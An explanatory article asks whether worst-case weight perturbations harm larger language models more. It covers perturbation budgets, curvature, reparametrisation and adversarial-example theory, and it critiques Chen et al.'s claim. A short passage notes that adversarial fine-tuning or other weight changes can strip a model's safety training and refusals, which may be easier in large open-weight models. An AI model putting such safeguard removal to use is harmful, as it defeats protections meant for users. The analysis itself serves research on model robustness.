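# Does a larger parameter count make worst-case weight perturbations more damaging in language models?

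## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights. These are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A weight perturbation is a change to those numbers. It can be deliberate, as when a company trains a finished model further on legal documents, or a by-product, as when an engineer rounds the numbers to save memory.

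Adding a little random noise to every weight of a modern language model usually leaves it answering questions about as well as before, but a change of the same size in a carefully chosen direction can make it produce nonsense. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe the region around the trained weights as a basin within which the model performs almost identically and outside which it loses all its abilities. They also suggest that a change in the chosen direction may do more damage in today's models than in earlier ones, because today's models have so many more parameters.

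### A model with two weights

The terms are easiest to learn on a model small enough to work out by hand. The model used here has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). In its two training examples, the correct output is 20 for the input (10, 0) and 3 for the input (0, 1). The weights θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 3 get both right.

The loss is a single number for how wrong a model is on some set of data, and training consists of lowering it. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. For the toy model, half the sum of the squared errors will do:

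L(θ₁, θ₂) = ½(10θ₁ − 20)² + ½(θ₂ − 3)²

The loss is zero at (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 3). Raising θ₁ by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.5, while raising θ₂ by 0.1 increases it to only 0.005. The first change does a hundred times as much damage because θ₁ multiplies an input of 10 and θ₂ multiplies an input of 1.

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. At the point (2.1, 3.1) the gradient is (10, 0.1). At (2, 3) it is (0, 0), so it doesn't show which direction of perturbation would raise the loss most.

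That information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The toy model's Hessian has the rows (100, 0) and (0, 1). A Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue for each is the curvature along it. Here the eigenvectors are the two axes, and the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. In a real network, each eigenvector mixes many weights. The largest eigenvalue is the top curvature, which many papers call sharpness.

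For a small perturbation δ, with g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum of the loss, the middle term (the gradient term) is zero, and a step δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λr², where r is the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With r = 0.1, this gives the earlier values of 0.5 and 0.005. But a trained language model is rarely at an exact minimum, least of all on data it did not train on, so the gradient term matters too. The formula also describes only gentle slopes near the trained weights, so it cannot predict how far away the loss starts to rise steeply.

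### Random and worst-case directions

A random direction is chosen without looking at the model or the data, by drawing each entry of δ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and scaling the result to the desired length. In the toy model, a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2525 on average, so with only two weights, choosing the direction at random reduces the damage by only about half compared with the worst step.

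When a model has many weights, the worst step can raise the loss far more than a random step does. Near a minimum, a random step of length r raises the loss on average by ½r² times the mean of all the eigenvalues. If the toy model has a million weights, one with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 1, that mean falls to 1.0001. A random step of length 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.005 on average, while the worst step of the same length still raises it by 0.5. The random step does less damage because its direction is spread over all d dimensions, and its component along any given direction is typically about 1/√d of its length.

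The worst-case direction is the one that does the most damage among all the perturbations that some rule permits. If the rule is that δ may be at most r long, the worst case is the solution of a maximisation:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(θ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The budget is the rule that limits the perturbation. Other budgets are possible, such as a cap on how many weights may change, and the choice affects which of two models looks more fragile. The answer also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Maximising the loss only on mathematics problems gives a different perturbation direction from maximising it on ordinary text.

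Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. Even writing out the Hessian is infeasible, since for 1.5 billion weights it has about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers instead start from the trained weights and take some number of gradient ascent steps. This finds a damaging direction, but the true worst case is at least as damaging. A comparison between a small and a large model can therefore mislead, because the search may have come closer to the true maximum in one than in the other.

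### What Chen and colleagues claim

Chen and colleagues define the two cases in the same way, drawing the random direction from a Gaussian and finding the worst one by maximisation. In their introduction, they write that worst-case perturbations are "potentially more detrimental" in modern language models than in earlier, smaller models. They strengthen this to "potentially far more detrimental" in the later passage on worst-case directions. They argue that more parameters mean more dimensions, which leave more room for a harmful direction.

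Chen et al. (2026) qualify the claim with "potentially" and offer parameter count as an explanation, not as a result they measured. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, published under this new title at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that the landscape along worst-case directions is "consistently sharp and detrimental". This establishes that harmful directions exist in the models they examined, but it would also be true if the harm stayed the same or shrank as parameter count increased.

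### Smaller than what?

Chen and colleagues never define "earlier smaller models". The phrase could naturally refer to image classifiers, since much of the older research on loss landscapes used them. ResNet-50, a standard classifier from 2015, has about 26 million parameters. The phrase could also refer to early language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters.

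Today's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, are far bigger, and a trillion parameters is no longer remarkable. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* gives that figure for Kimi K2, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives it for the French company Mistral's latest model. In July 2026 Alibaba announced a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The largest is now Kimi K3.1 Pro; People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports its release.

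Most of these very large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks called experts and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the number it activates for each token. In the table below, the DeepSeek figures come from Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), an article on the race among Chinese developers to build larger models. The Kimi K3 figures come from *Kimi K3*, the model card from its developer, Moonshot AI. The last column shows how much of a random perturbation typically lies along any given direction.

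| Model | Released | Total parameters (d) | Activated per token | Typical share, 1/√d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 2015 | 26 million | all | 1 in 5,000 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 1 in 39,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1 in 820,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1 in 1.7 million |

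The total parameter count is the right value for d, since a perturbation can change any weight. But changing an expert that a token never passes through doesn't affect the prediction for that token, so for a single short answer the relevant number may be much closer to the activated parameter count. In Kimi K3, the activated count is under 4% of the total.

Kimi K3 has over 100,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but the two also differ in architecture, task, training data and training methods. If Kimi K3's worst-case direction turned out to be more harmful, any of these differences could be the cause. Isolating the effect of parameter count requires comparing models that differ in size and as little else as possible, and the phrase "earlier smaller models" does not specify such a comparison.

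### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the step from "more parameters" to "more harm" needs four premises.

1. In a space of very many dimensions a harmful direction almost surely exists, although most directions are safe.
2. The harm that this direction does grows with the number of dimensions.
3. Results that theorists have proved about changes to a network's inputs also hold for changes to its weights.
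4. Training larger models does not cancel the effect.

The first is the safest. Setting every weight to zero would trivially ruin a model, so the claim is only substantive if the change is small. Measurements of the Hessian support it. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, by Tang, Gu and colleagues, starts from an older observation that trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. It adds that the eigenvalues follow a power law in both image networks and language models, so the k-th largest shrinks in proportion to some fixed power of k. Suppose, for illustration, that the k-th eigenvalue were 1/k of the largest. In a network with a billion weights, the average eigenvalue would then be about one 47-millionth of the largest, and a random step would do correspondingly less damage than an equally long step in the steepest direction. A random step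 is also very unlikely to line up with a steep direction. For a network the size of GPT-2, the probability that a random perturbation has even a thousandth of its length along one given direction is below 2e⁻⁷⁵⁰.

None of this establishes the second premise. In the toy model, the damage from the worst step stayed at 0.5 as the number of weights went from two to a million, because the formula ½λr² depends only on the top curvature λ and the perturbation's length r. The random step became less damaging. The gap between random and worst-case damage can therefore widen enormously while worst-case damage stays the same, and a widening gap is easy to mistake for growing fragility. Near a minimum, worst-case damage grows with network size only if the top curvature rises or the budget allows larger networks a longer perturbation. The second condition depends on how perturbation size is measured,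 and some common budgets meet it.

The third idea, that more dimensions mean more vulnerability, comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels an attacker has changed by barely visible amounts so that a classifier mislabels them. Pixels and weights are both long lists of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to either, so the analogy is reasonable as a first guess. It might fail, though, because changing a weight affects the model's answers to every input, while changing an image affects only the answer to that image. Training also chooses the weights to reduce the loss, but it doesn't choose the pixels.

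This leads to the fourth premise. Engineers who make a network wider usually also shrink the initial weights, and often the size of the training steps. Training also tends to avoid regions where the loss curves very sharply. In the toy model, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error in θ₁ by 1 − 100η, so for any η above 0.02 each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights never settle. In general, plain gradient descent with steps of size η cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η, however many weights there are. Language models are trained with more elaborate methods, for which the limit takes another form, but the example shows that curvature depends partly on the training recipe.

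The published version of the paper gives a further reason to doubt the fourth premise. Chen et al. use the size of the basin to derive a bound on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, including adversarial fine-tuning. If larger models have larger basins, the bound might improve with scale even as the number of dimensions rises.

### Where the answer matters

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, follows gradients, so it never moves the weights at random. Chen et al. find that adversarial fine-tuning moves them nearly along the worst-case direction and rapidly degrades the model's abilities. Compression usually rounds every weight slightly, and engineers would want to know whether rounding errors that happen to line up with a steep direction are a greater risk in a trillion-parameter model than in a small one. A hardware fault can flip a single bit of one stored weight,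 which is a tiny perturbation when measured by the number of weights changed but possibly an enormous one when measured by its length. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but changes to the weights can undo it. If a smaller perturbation is enough to do so in a larger model, then the largest open-weight models are also the ones whose refusals are easiest to remove.

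## How the size of a weight change is measured

Whether the worst perturbation does more damage in a larger model depends on which perturbations count as equally large in the two models. Researchers define this size limit, or budget, in several ways, and the differences between these definitions grow with the parameter count. Switching from one definition to another can reverse which of two models is damaged more.

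### Six budgets

The simplest limit on a perturbation δ is a fixed maximum length r, which is the same for models of every size. If a perturbation of length 1 is spread evenly over 70 billion weights, each weight changes by less than four millionths.

One way to limit the size of a worst-case perturbation is to fix a noise level per weight and let the perturbation be as long as random noise at that level. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a length of about σ√d, because the noise on each weight adds about σ² to the squared length.

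A fixed relative length limits δ to some fraction ρ of the length of θ, say 1%. If the typical size of a weight is the same in larger models, this limit also grows as √d. But wider networks usually have smaller weights. A common initialisation gives the n² weights in a square layer of width n a typical size of 1/√n, so the layer's weight vector has length √n and the limit grows only as the fourth root of the layer's parameter count.

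A limit on the change to each weight lets every entry of δ be as large as ε in either direction. This limit suits rounding to an evenly spaced grid. It also roughly suits fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) treats Adam as a smoothed form of a method that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient.

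Limiting the number of changed weights to k means that at most k entries of δ are nonzero. The change to each weight also needs a limit, because setting a single weight to an enormous value could ruin a network. For bit flips, the number format used to store the weights sets that limit.

The last budget is based on how a change affects a layer's output. A linear layer is a matrix W that turns an input x into Wx, and the spectral norm of a change ΔW is the largest factor by which ΔW lengthens any vector. In a square layer of width 4,096, random noise of 0.003 per weight has length 12.3 but a spectral norm of only about 0.38. Moving every weight by exactly 0.003, with signs that all push the output the same way for some input, also gives a change of length 12.3, but its spectral norm is 12.3, about 32 times that of the noise.

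Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, use a version that measures vectors by their root-mean-square entry:

RMS(ΔW x) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · RMS(x)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm multiplied by √(number of inputs / number of outputs). Limiting it limits how far a typical entry of the layer's output can move, however wide the layer is. They note that the inequality is nearly an equality for gradient updates, which line up with the layer's inputs. For a whole network, they scale each layer's norm to reflect the layer's place in the architecture, then take the largest. They wanted to find learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones, but setting an attacker's budget also requires knowing how far weights can move before outputs change by a given amount.

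### The worst step under each budget

For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. With a fixed length, this product equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the worst step points straight along the gradient:

largest rise ≈ r‖g‖₂

With a maximum change per weight, the attacker can treat each weight separately. Moving weight i by ε in the direction of its gradient entry adds ε|gᵢ|, and adding these up gives

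largest rise ≈ ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's entries with their signs dropped. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give a single formula for the worst first-order step that covers both cases and a whole family of budgets between them.

In the toy model with two weights, the gradient g at (2.1, 3.1) is (10, 0.1). Limiting the length of the weight change to 0.1 allows a first-order rise in loss of up to 1.00, and limiting the change in each weight to 0.1 allows up to 1.01. The two results are close because almost all of the gradient is in one weight. When the gradient is spread evenly over d weights, ‖g‖₁ is √d times ‖g‖₂, so the per-weight limit allows a rise √d times as large as the same limit on length.

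Suppose model A has a million weights and a gradient of length 1, model B has a billion weights and a gradient of length ½, and both gradients are spread evenly across the weights. If the weight change has a length of 0.01, the worst step raises A's loss by 0.01 and B's by 0.005, so B looks half as fragile as A. If each weight in the same models can instead change by at most 0.00001, the worst step raises A's loss by 0.01 and B's by 0.158, so B looks about sixteen times as fragile as A.

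In the toy model, as at any minimum, the gradient is zero and a weight change of size r raises the loss by at most ½r²λ, where λ is the largest curvature. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) derives the same expression for the highest loss within a ball around a minimum, up to a factor that depends on the loss at the minimum. Away from a minimum, the gradient also contributes. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 from (2.1, 3.1) in the toy model raises the loss by 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from the gradient and 0.5 from the curvature. Doubling the step doubles the gradient's contribution and quadruples the curvature's.

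The table gives the first-order result for all six budgets. The singular values in its last row are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions, and the largest is the spectral norm.

| Budget | Largest first-order rise in loss | Greatest length allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length r | r‖g‖₂ | r |
| Per-weight noise σ | σ√d ‖g‖₂ | σ√d |
| Relative length ρ | ρ‖θ‖₂‖g‖₂ | ρ‖θ‖₂ |
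| Maximum change ε per weight | ε‖g‖₁ | ε√d |
| At most k weights changed, each by at most ε | ε times the sum of the k largest gradient entries, signs dropped | ε√k |
| Spectral norm s per layer | s times the sum of the singular values of the layer's gradient, added over layers | s√n per square layer of width n |

### Random directions and the factor √d

A random direction of the same length does much less. Only about 1/√d of its length lies along the gradient, so its typical first-order effect is

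r‖g‖₂/√d

In a model with 7 billion weights, the first-order effect of a random perturbation on the loss is typically about 84,000 times smaller than that of the worst-case perturbation of the same size. The random effect is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so it averages to zero. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same contrast holds when perturbations are scaled to the size of each weight. For small perturbations, the gradient does not affect the average damage but largely determines the worst-case damage, unless the model is at a minimum.

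As models grow, whether the worst-case effect rises or the random effect falls depends on how the size of the weight change is fixed. If the total length r and the gradient g stay fixed while the parameter count d increases, the worst-case effect stays at r‖g‖₂ and the random effect shrinks. If the per-weight noise σ is fixed instead of the length, the random effect stays at σ‖g‖₂ and the worst-case effect grows as √d. The ratio of the worst-case effect to the random effect is the same in both cases, but the larger model is more fragile only when the per-weight noise is fixed.

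### The budget that Chen et al. chose

Chen et al. match the worst-case perturbation to Gaussian noise in size by setting its squared length to d, the expected squared length of a standard Gaussian draw. Scaled to a given σ, the perturbation has length σ√d. They find that Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, largely keeps its safety behaviour under noise of σ = 0.003. The table applies that σ to three sizes of model, and its last two columns assume that the gradient's length and the top curvature stay the same.

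| Parameters | Matching length at σ = 0.003 | First-order worst case, relative to smallest | Second-order worst case, relative to smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 251 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 70 billion | 794 | 11.8 | 140 |

So the attacker of the 70-billion-parameter model may take a step almost twelve times as long as the attacker of the smallest one. Part of the effect that Chen et al. expect from higher dimension would follow from this choice alone, even if the larger model's landscape were no steeper in any direction. (The growth factors describe small σ. At lengths in the tens or hundreds the worst direction has probably wrecked any of these models long before, and the formulas no longer apply.)

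The choice still makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare the worst direction with noise of the same length within each model. It may even be realistic for some attacks. With the same learning rate and number of steps, fine-tuning with Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount in a small model as in a large one, so the total movement is longer in the large model. Engineers usually lower the learning rate for larger models, though, which removes some of the extra length.

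The theorem in the same paper uses a fixed length. It limits how much any fine-tuning of length r can lower the score of a smoothed model, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before it answers. With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 0.9, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 once r reaches 1.28σ, or about 0.004. In Qwen2.5-7B, the noise has a length of 251, some 65,000 times as long. The gap is a factor of about √d because the guarantee must hold in every direction, so it can't rely on the dilution that makes random noise harmless. The guaranteed length depends on σ and the score but not on the parameter count. Two models with equally wide basins therefore get the same protection when the budget is length, even if their sizes differ greatly, but the larger model gets less when the budget is per-weight noise.

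### A single layer of growing width

A layer with n inputs and one output shows how width alone affects the damage each budget allows. The output is w·z, where w is the vector of weights and z the vector of inputs, and damage means the change in this output. For simplicity, every input has absolute value 1. If an attacker changes every weight by ε, choosing each sign to do the most harm, each weight contributes ε and the output changes by ε‖z‖₁ = εn. With random signs, most contributions cancel and the output typically changes by ε√n.

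| Perturbation | n = 100 | n = 2,500 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every weight moved by 0.001, harmful signs | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Every weight moved by 0.001, random signs | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Length 0.01, worst direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spectral norm 0.1/√n, worst direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The values in the third row grow with width even though the perturbation's length is fixed, because the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is z, and z gets longer as the layer gets wider. Fixing the length therefore doesn't remove every effect of width. Whether a real network has this growth depends on its parametrisation.

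The fourth row uses a rule from *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023). The paper shows that for a network to keep learning useful internal features at any width, the spectral norms of its weight matrices and of their updates should scale as √(outputs/inputs), which is 1/√n here. Under this rule, the worst case stays constant as n grows. The paper contrasts the rule with the common practice of scaling by length or by the size of individual entries.

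Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) prove bounds of the kind in the first row for whole classifiers in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. They measure damage by the loss of margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. When the attacker may change only the final layer, by at most ε per weight, the margin moves by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. The attacker can reach this bound by lowering one score and raising the other, which accounts for the factor of two. For an earlier layer, the bound multiplies ε‖z‖₁ by a norm of each later weight matrix, since every later layer can amplify the error. When all the layers change at once, these errors add up, and each is computed on inputs that the earlier changes have already inflated.

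Weight changes whose signs are chosen to harm the answer to one input often help on another, so the worst case over a whole dataset is milder than the sum of the worst cases for single inputs. This offsetting effect gives less protection than it seems to in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The next layer then receives no negative inputs, so raising all the weights into one of its units by ε raises that unit's total input for every example.

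The bounds of Tsai and colleagues show what effect width could have under a cap of ε per weight, but they don't show that this effect occurs. Their main experiments tested whether training against the bound makes one small handwritten-digit classifier, with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, more robust.

Shrinking the cap on the change per weight as 1/n also makes it neutral, because εn stays constant. Xu and colleagues extend this to deep networks with smooth activation functions. When the weight change is measured as n times the largest change in any weight, the slope and curvature of the loss both have upper bounds that do not depend on width. With the rescaled spectral norm of Large and colleagues, the slope still has such a bound, but the bound on the curvature can grow as √n. The flat fourth row may therefore hold only to first order, and a budget that is fair to wide networks for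 small steps may not be fair for larger ones.

### A small network inside a larger one

A simple argument seems to support the claim that larger models are more fragile. If we add units that do nothing to a trained small network and leave its original weights unchanged, the larger network computes the same function. Any perturbation of the small network can also be applied to the larger one by leaving the new weights unchanged, and it has the same length and does the same damage. Perturbing the new weights as well may do more damage, so the larger network's worst case at a given length is at least as damaging as the small network's.

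*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to build such a network. Two of them leave the original weights unchanged, so the argument holds for those two. In one, the extra units have outgoing weights of zero, so their output doesn't reach the next layer. In the other, the extra units have incoming weights that keep their output at zero.

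The argument fails for the remaining construction, which replaces a unit with several copies that have the same incoming weights and divide the original outgoing weight among them. With four equal copies, reproducing a change to the original unit's incoming weights requires making that change in every copy, which doubles its total length. Reproducing a change to the outgoing weight requires a total change half as long as the original. If the small network was most sensitive to changes in its incoming weights, the larger one may therefore be less fragile, even though it computes the same function.

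*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the loss landscape of a wide network contains every critical point (a point of zero gradient) of all narrower ones. The proof replicates units by copying their incoming weights and splitting their outgoing ones. Fukumizu and colleagues find that adding inactive units instead does not generally preserve critical points in networks with smooth activation functions. In ReLU networks, silencing the extra units through their incoming weights does preserve minima. A wide ReLU network therefore has minima at which the worst-case weight perturbation is at least as damaging as in the narrow network, and the extra parameters add flat directions.

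The argument shows that a larger network has some setting of its weights that is at least as fragile as the small network, but this doesn't settle the question for separately trained models. A 70-billion-parameter model is trained from random weights and uses all of them, rather than being a 7-billion-parameter model padded with dead units. Training may end at a point where many units share each computation, as the replicated copies do, so that no small perturbation can do much damage, or at a point where small perturbations do more. The larger model will also have learned a different function, with a lower loss, while the argument compares only networks that compute the same function.

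### The same function written with different weights

The sizes of weight changes are hard to compare even between two networks with the same number of parameters. Because a ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. Dinh and colleagues use this to show that for any minimum with nonzero curvature, another set of weights computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large maximum curvature.

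The same size of weight change can do different amounts of damage to two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network with two weights outputs θ₁θ₂x, its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². Kwon and colleagues illustrate the problem with the points (1, 1) and (3, ⅓), which both fit the example perfectly and give the same output for every input. The largest curvature of the loss at these points is θ₁² + θ₂², which is 2 at the first and 9.1 at the second. A worst-case step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.046 at (3, ⅓).

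Dinh and colleagues give an extreme example of this. For any perturbation length r, one can shrink a layer until its weight vector is no longer than r and enlarge the next layer to compensate. An attacker limited to length r can then set the shrunken layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The result of comparing two models at equal perturbation length therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide scale between their layers.

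The objection was to the theory that flat minima generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data. It is a severe objection to that theory because performance on new data depends only on the function the model computes. It is weaker against a claim about attacks on weights, because fine-tuning, rounding and hardware faults act on the stored numbers, and a model whose numbers are badly balanced may be easier to break in some of these ways. An attacker limited to a perturbation of fixed length can do more damage at (3, ⅓) than at (1, 1). But rounding to a fixed number of significant digits perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so it affects the two points equally.

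Dividing the size of the change by the length of θ does not resolve the objection. The point (3, ⅓) is farther from zero than (1, 1), so a limit of 7% of the length of θ allows a step of about 0.1 at (1, 1) and about 0.21 at (3, ⅓). The worst-case damage at the two points then differs by a factor of twenty, compared with four without the division.

Kwon and colleagues answer this objection by making the allowed change to each weight proportional to the weight's size. They divide every entry of δ by the absolute value of the corresponding weight and limit the length of the result to ρ. In the example, an attacker with ρ = 0.1 can then do the same damage at both points, about 0.011. They prove that this invariance holds for every rescaling of weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Dividing by the norm of a whole layer is not enough, because one can rescale single units within the layer. *A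 Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) addresses the same objection with a measure of flatness that stays fixed when one layer's weights are multiplied by a number and another's are divided by it.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also allow other weight changes that leave the function the same. Their attention mechanism decides how much each token draws on each other token, and in its basic form the scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and compensating in the second leaves the scores unchanged. If each matrix has 128 columns, 16,384 numbers can vary in this way without affecting the function. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that weight-by-weight scaling misses this freedom, since the invertible matrix mixes weights together.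 They treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure perturbations along the shortest curved paths between such points. Weight-by-weight scaling is a first-order approximation to their measure. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also merges equivalent settings before defining flatness. It includes the reordering of hidden units among the symmetries that make raw distances between weights hard to interpret.

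Scale-invariant measures make it possible to compare two ways of writing the same network. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such measures on a wide range of models but restricted their comparisons to models that share a loss surface, which excludes any difference in width or depth. They also warn that their measure still depends on the scale of a classifier's output. Once a model gets every training example right, enlarging its output scores drives the measured sharpness towards zero without changing any of its answers. A larger model could therefore look more robust simply because it is more confident.

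Scale-invariant measures also involve a choice between length and change per weight. In one set of experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues let every weight move by up to 0.2% of its own size. Kwon and colleagues divide each entry of δ by its weight before measuring the length. By their measure, the largest change within the 0.2% limit has a length of 45 in a model with 0.5 billion weights and 529 in one with 70 billion.

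## The argument borrowed from adversarial inputs

Chen et al. support their claim about weights with two theorems about inputs, from *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) and *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021). Both papers try to explain why adversarial examples exist. Chen et al. use them to support the first premise, that a high-dimensional space almost surely contains a harmful direction. Let m be the input dimension (for an image, the number of pixel values), n the width of a hidden layer and d, as before, the parameter count.

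### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a weighted sum over many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, which earlier researchers had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their argument is the single-layer example from the discussion of budgets, with weights and inputs swapped. If a classifier computes w·x and answers by its sign, an attacker who may change each of m pixels by up to ε can move the sum by up to εm times the average absolute weight.

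They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate of a linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size only lowered that error rate to 86.2%, while training on adversarial digits lowered it to 17.9%.

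How much the input dimension m matters depends on the scale of the weights. If pixel values are around 1 and weights are around 1/√m, the usual scale at initialisation, then the image has length √m, the weight vector has length 1 and the output is around 1. The image is therefore about 1 away from the decision boundary, where the answer changes, which is only 1/√m of its length. That fraction is 1/28 for an MNIST digit and about 1/450 for a photograph with 200,000 values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also names high input dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples for linear classifiers.

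Deep networks may not be linear enough for this to be the whole explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points at which a network's output changes slope and found significantly more of them along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That may be too strong, because the output can stay almost linear despite many small changes in slope.

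### How random and adversarial noise compare

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest random change to an input that alters a classifier's answer with the smallest adversarial one. If the decision boundary is flat enough, the random change has to be about √m times as long, where m is the number of input dimensions. An attacker who can pick the worst change only within a random subspace of s dimensions needs one √(m/s) times as long as the true worst case, which is only ten times as long when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. For four image classifiers and subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average measured length was within 10% of the prediction.

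This is good evidence that, for inputs, harmful directions coexist with many safe ones, but it is not evidence that harm grows with dimension. The formula takes the worst-case distance as given and predicts how much farther random noise must move an image to cross the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues call this a blessing of dimensionality, because a classifier can withstand random noise even when an image lies very close to the boundary.

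The flatness condition also becomes stricter as the dimension rises. For a single random direction, the theorem requires the boundary's curvature multiplied by the worst-case distance to be at most 0.2/m, where m is the number of pixels. For a model with 7 billion weights, that limit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the square-root rule might still hold for a language model's weights, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

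### What the two theorems prove

Daniely and Schacham consider ReLU networks of fixed depth with random Gaussian weights and a single output, whose sign is the answer. Each layer must be much narrower than the one before. They prove that for any nonzero input x, following the gradient from x for a distance of about ‖x‖/√m (up to logarithmic factors) changes the answer with probability approaching 1 as m grows.

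The proof shows that, for an input of length √m, the output is rarely larger than √(ln m) and the gradient stays above a fixed constant throughout a region around the input. Following the gradient for a distance proportional to √(ln m) therefore takes the output past zero. The narrowing layers keep the gradient from vanishing, because a random matrix that maps many values to few can still produce an output in any direction after the ReLU units have set a large share of its inputs to zero.

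Bubeck and colleagues drop the requirement that layers narrow, but their proof covers only one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

Here each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. If ψ is smooth, the argument only requires the width n to be far below an exponential in m, while ReLU also requires n to exceed m by a logarithmic factor. For an input of length √m, the output and its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √m. One gradient step of constant length, which is again about ‖x‖/√m, is therefore enough to change the answer.

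The dimension in both results is the input dimension m, not the parameter count. Widening the network adds parameters but doesn't shorten the harmful step. Bubeck and colleagues tested this on networks with one hidden layer of up to a million units, and the smallest step that changed the answer stayed roughly constant.

Later papers extend the theory to more kinds of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for random two-layer networks, the relative length of the harmful change tends to zero as input dimension and width grow together. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional ones, for which Daniely and Schacham had conjectured a similar result.

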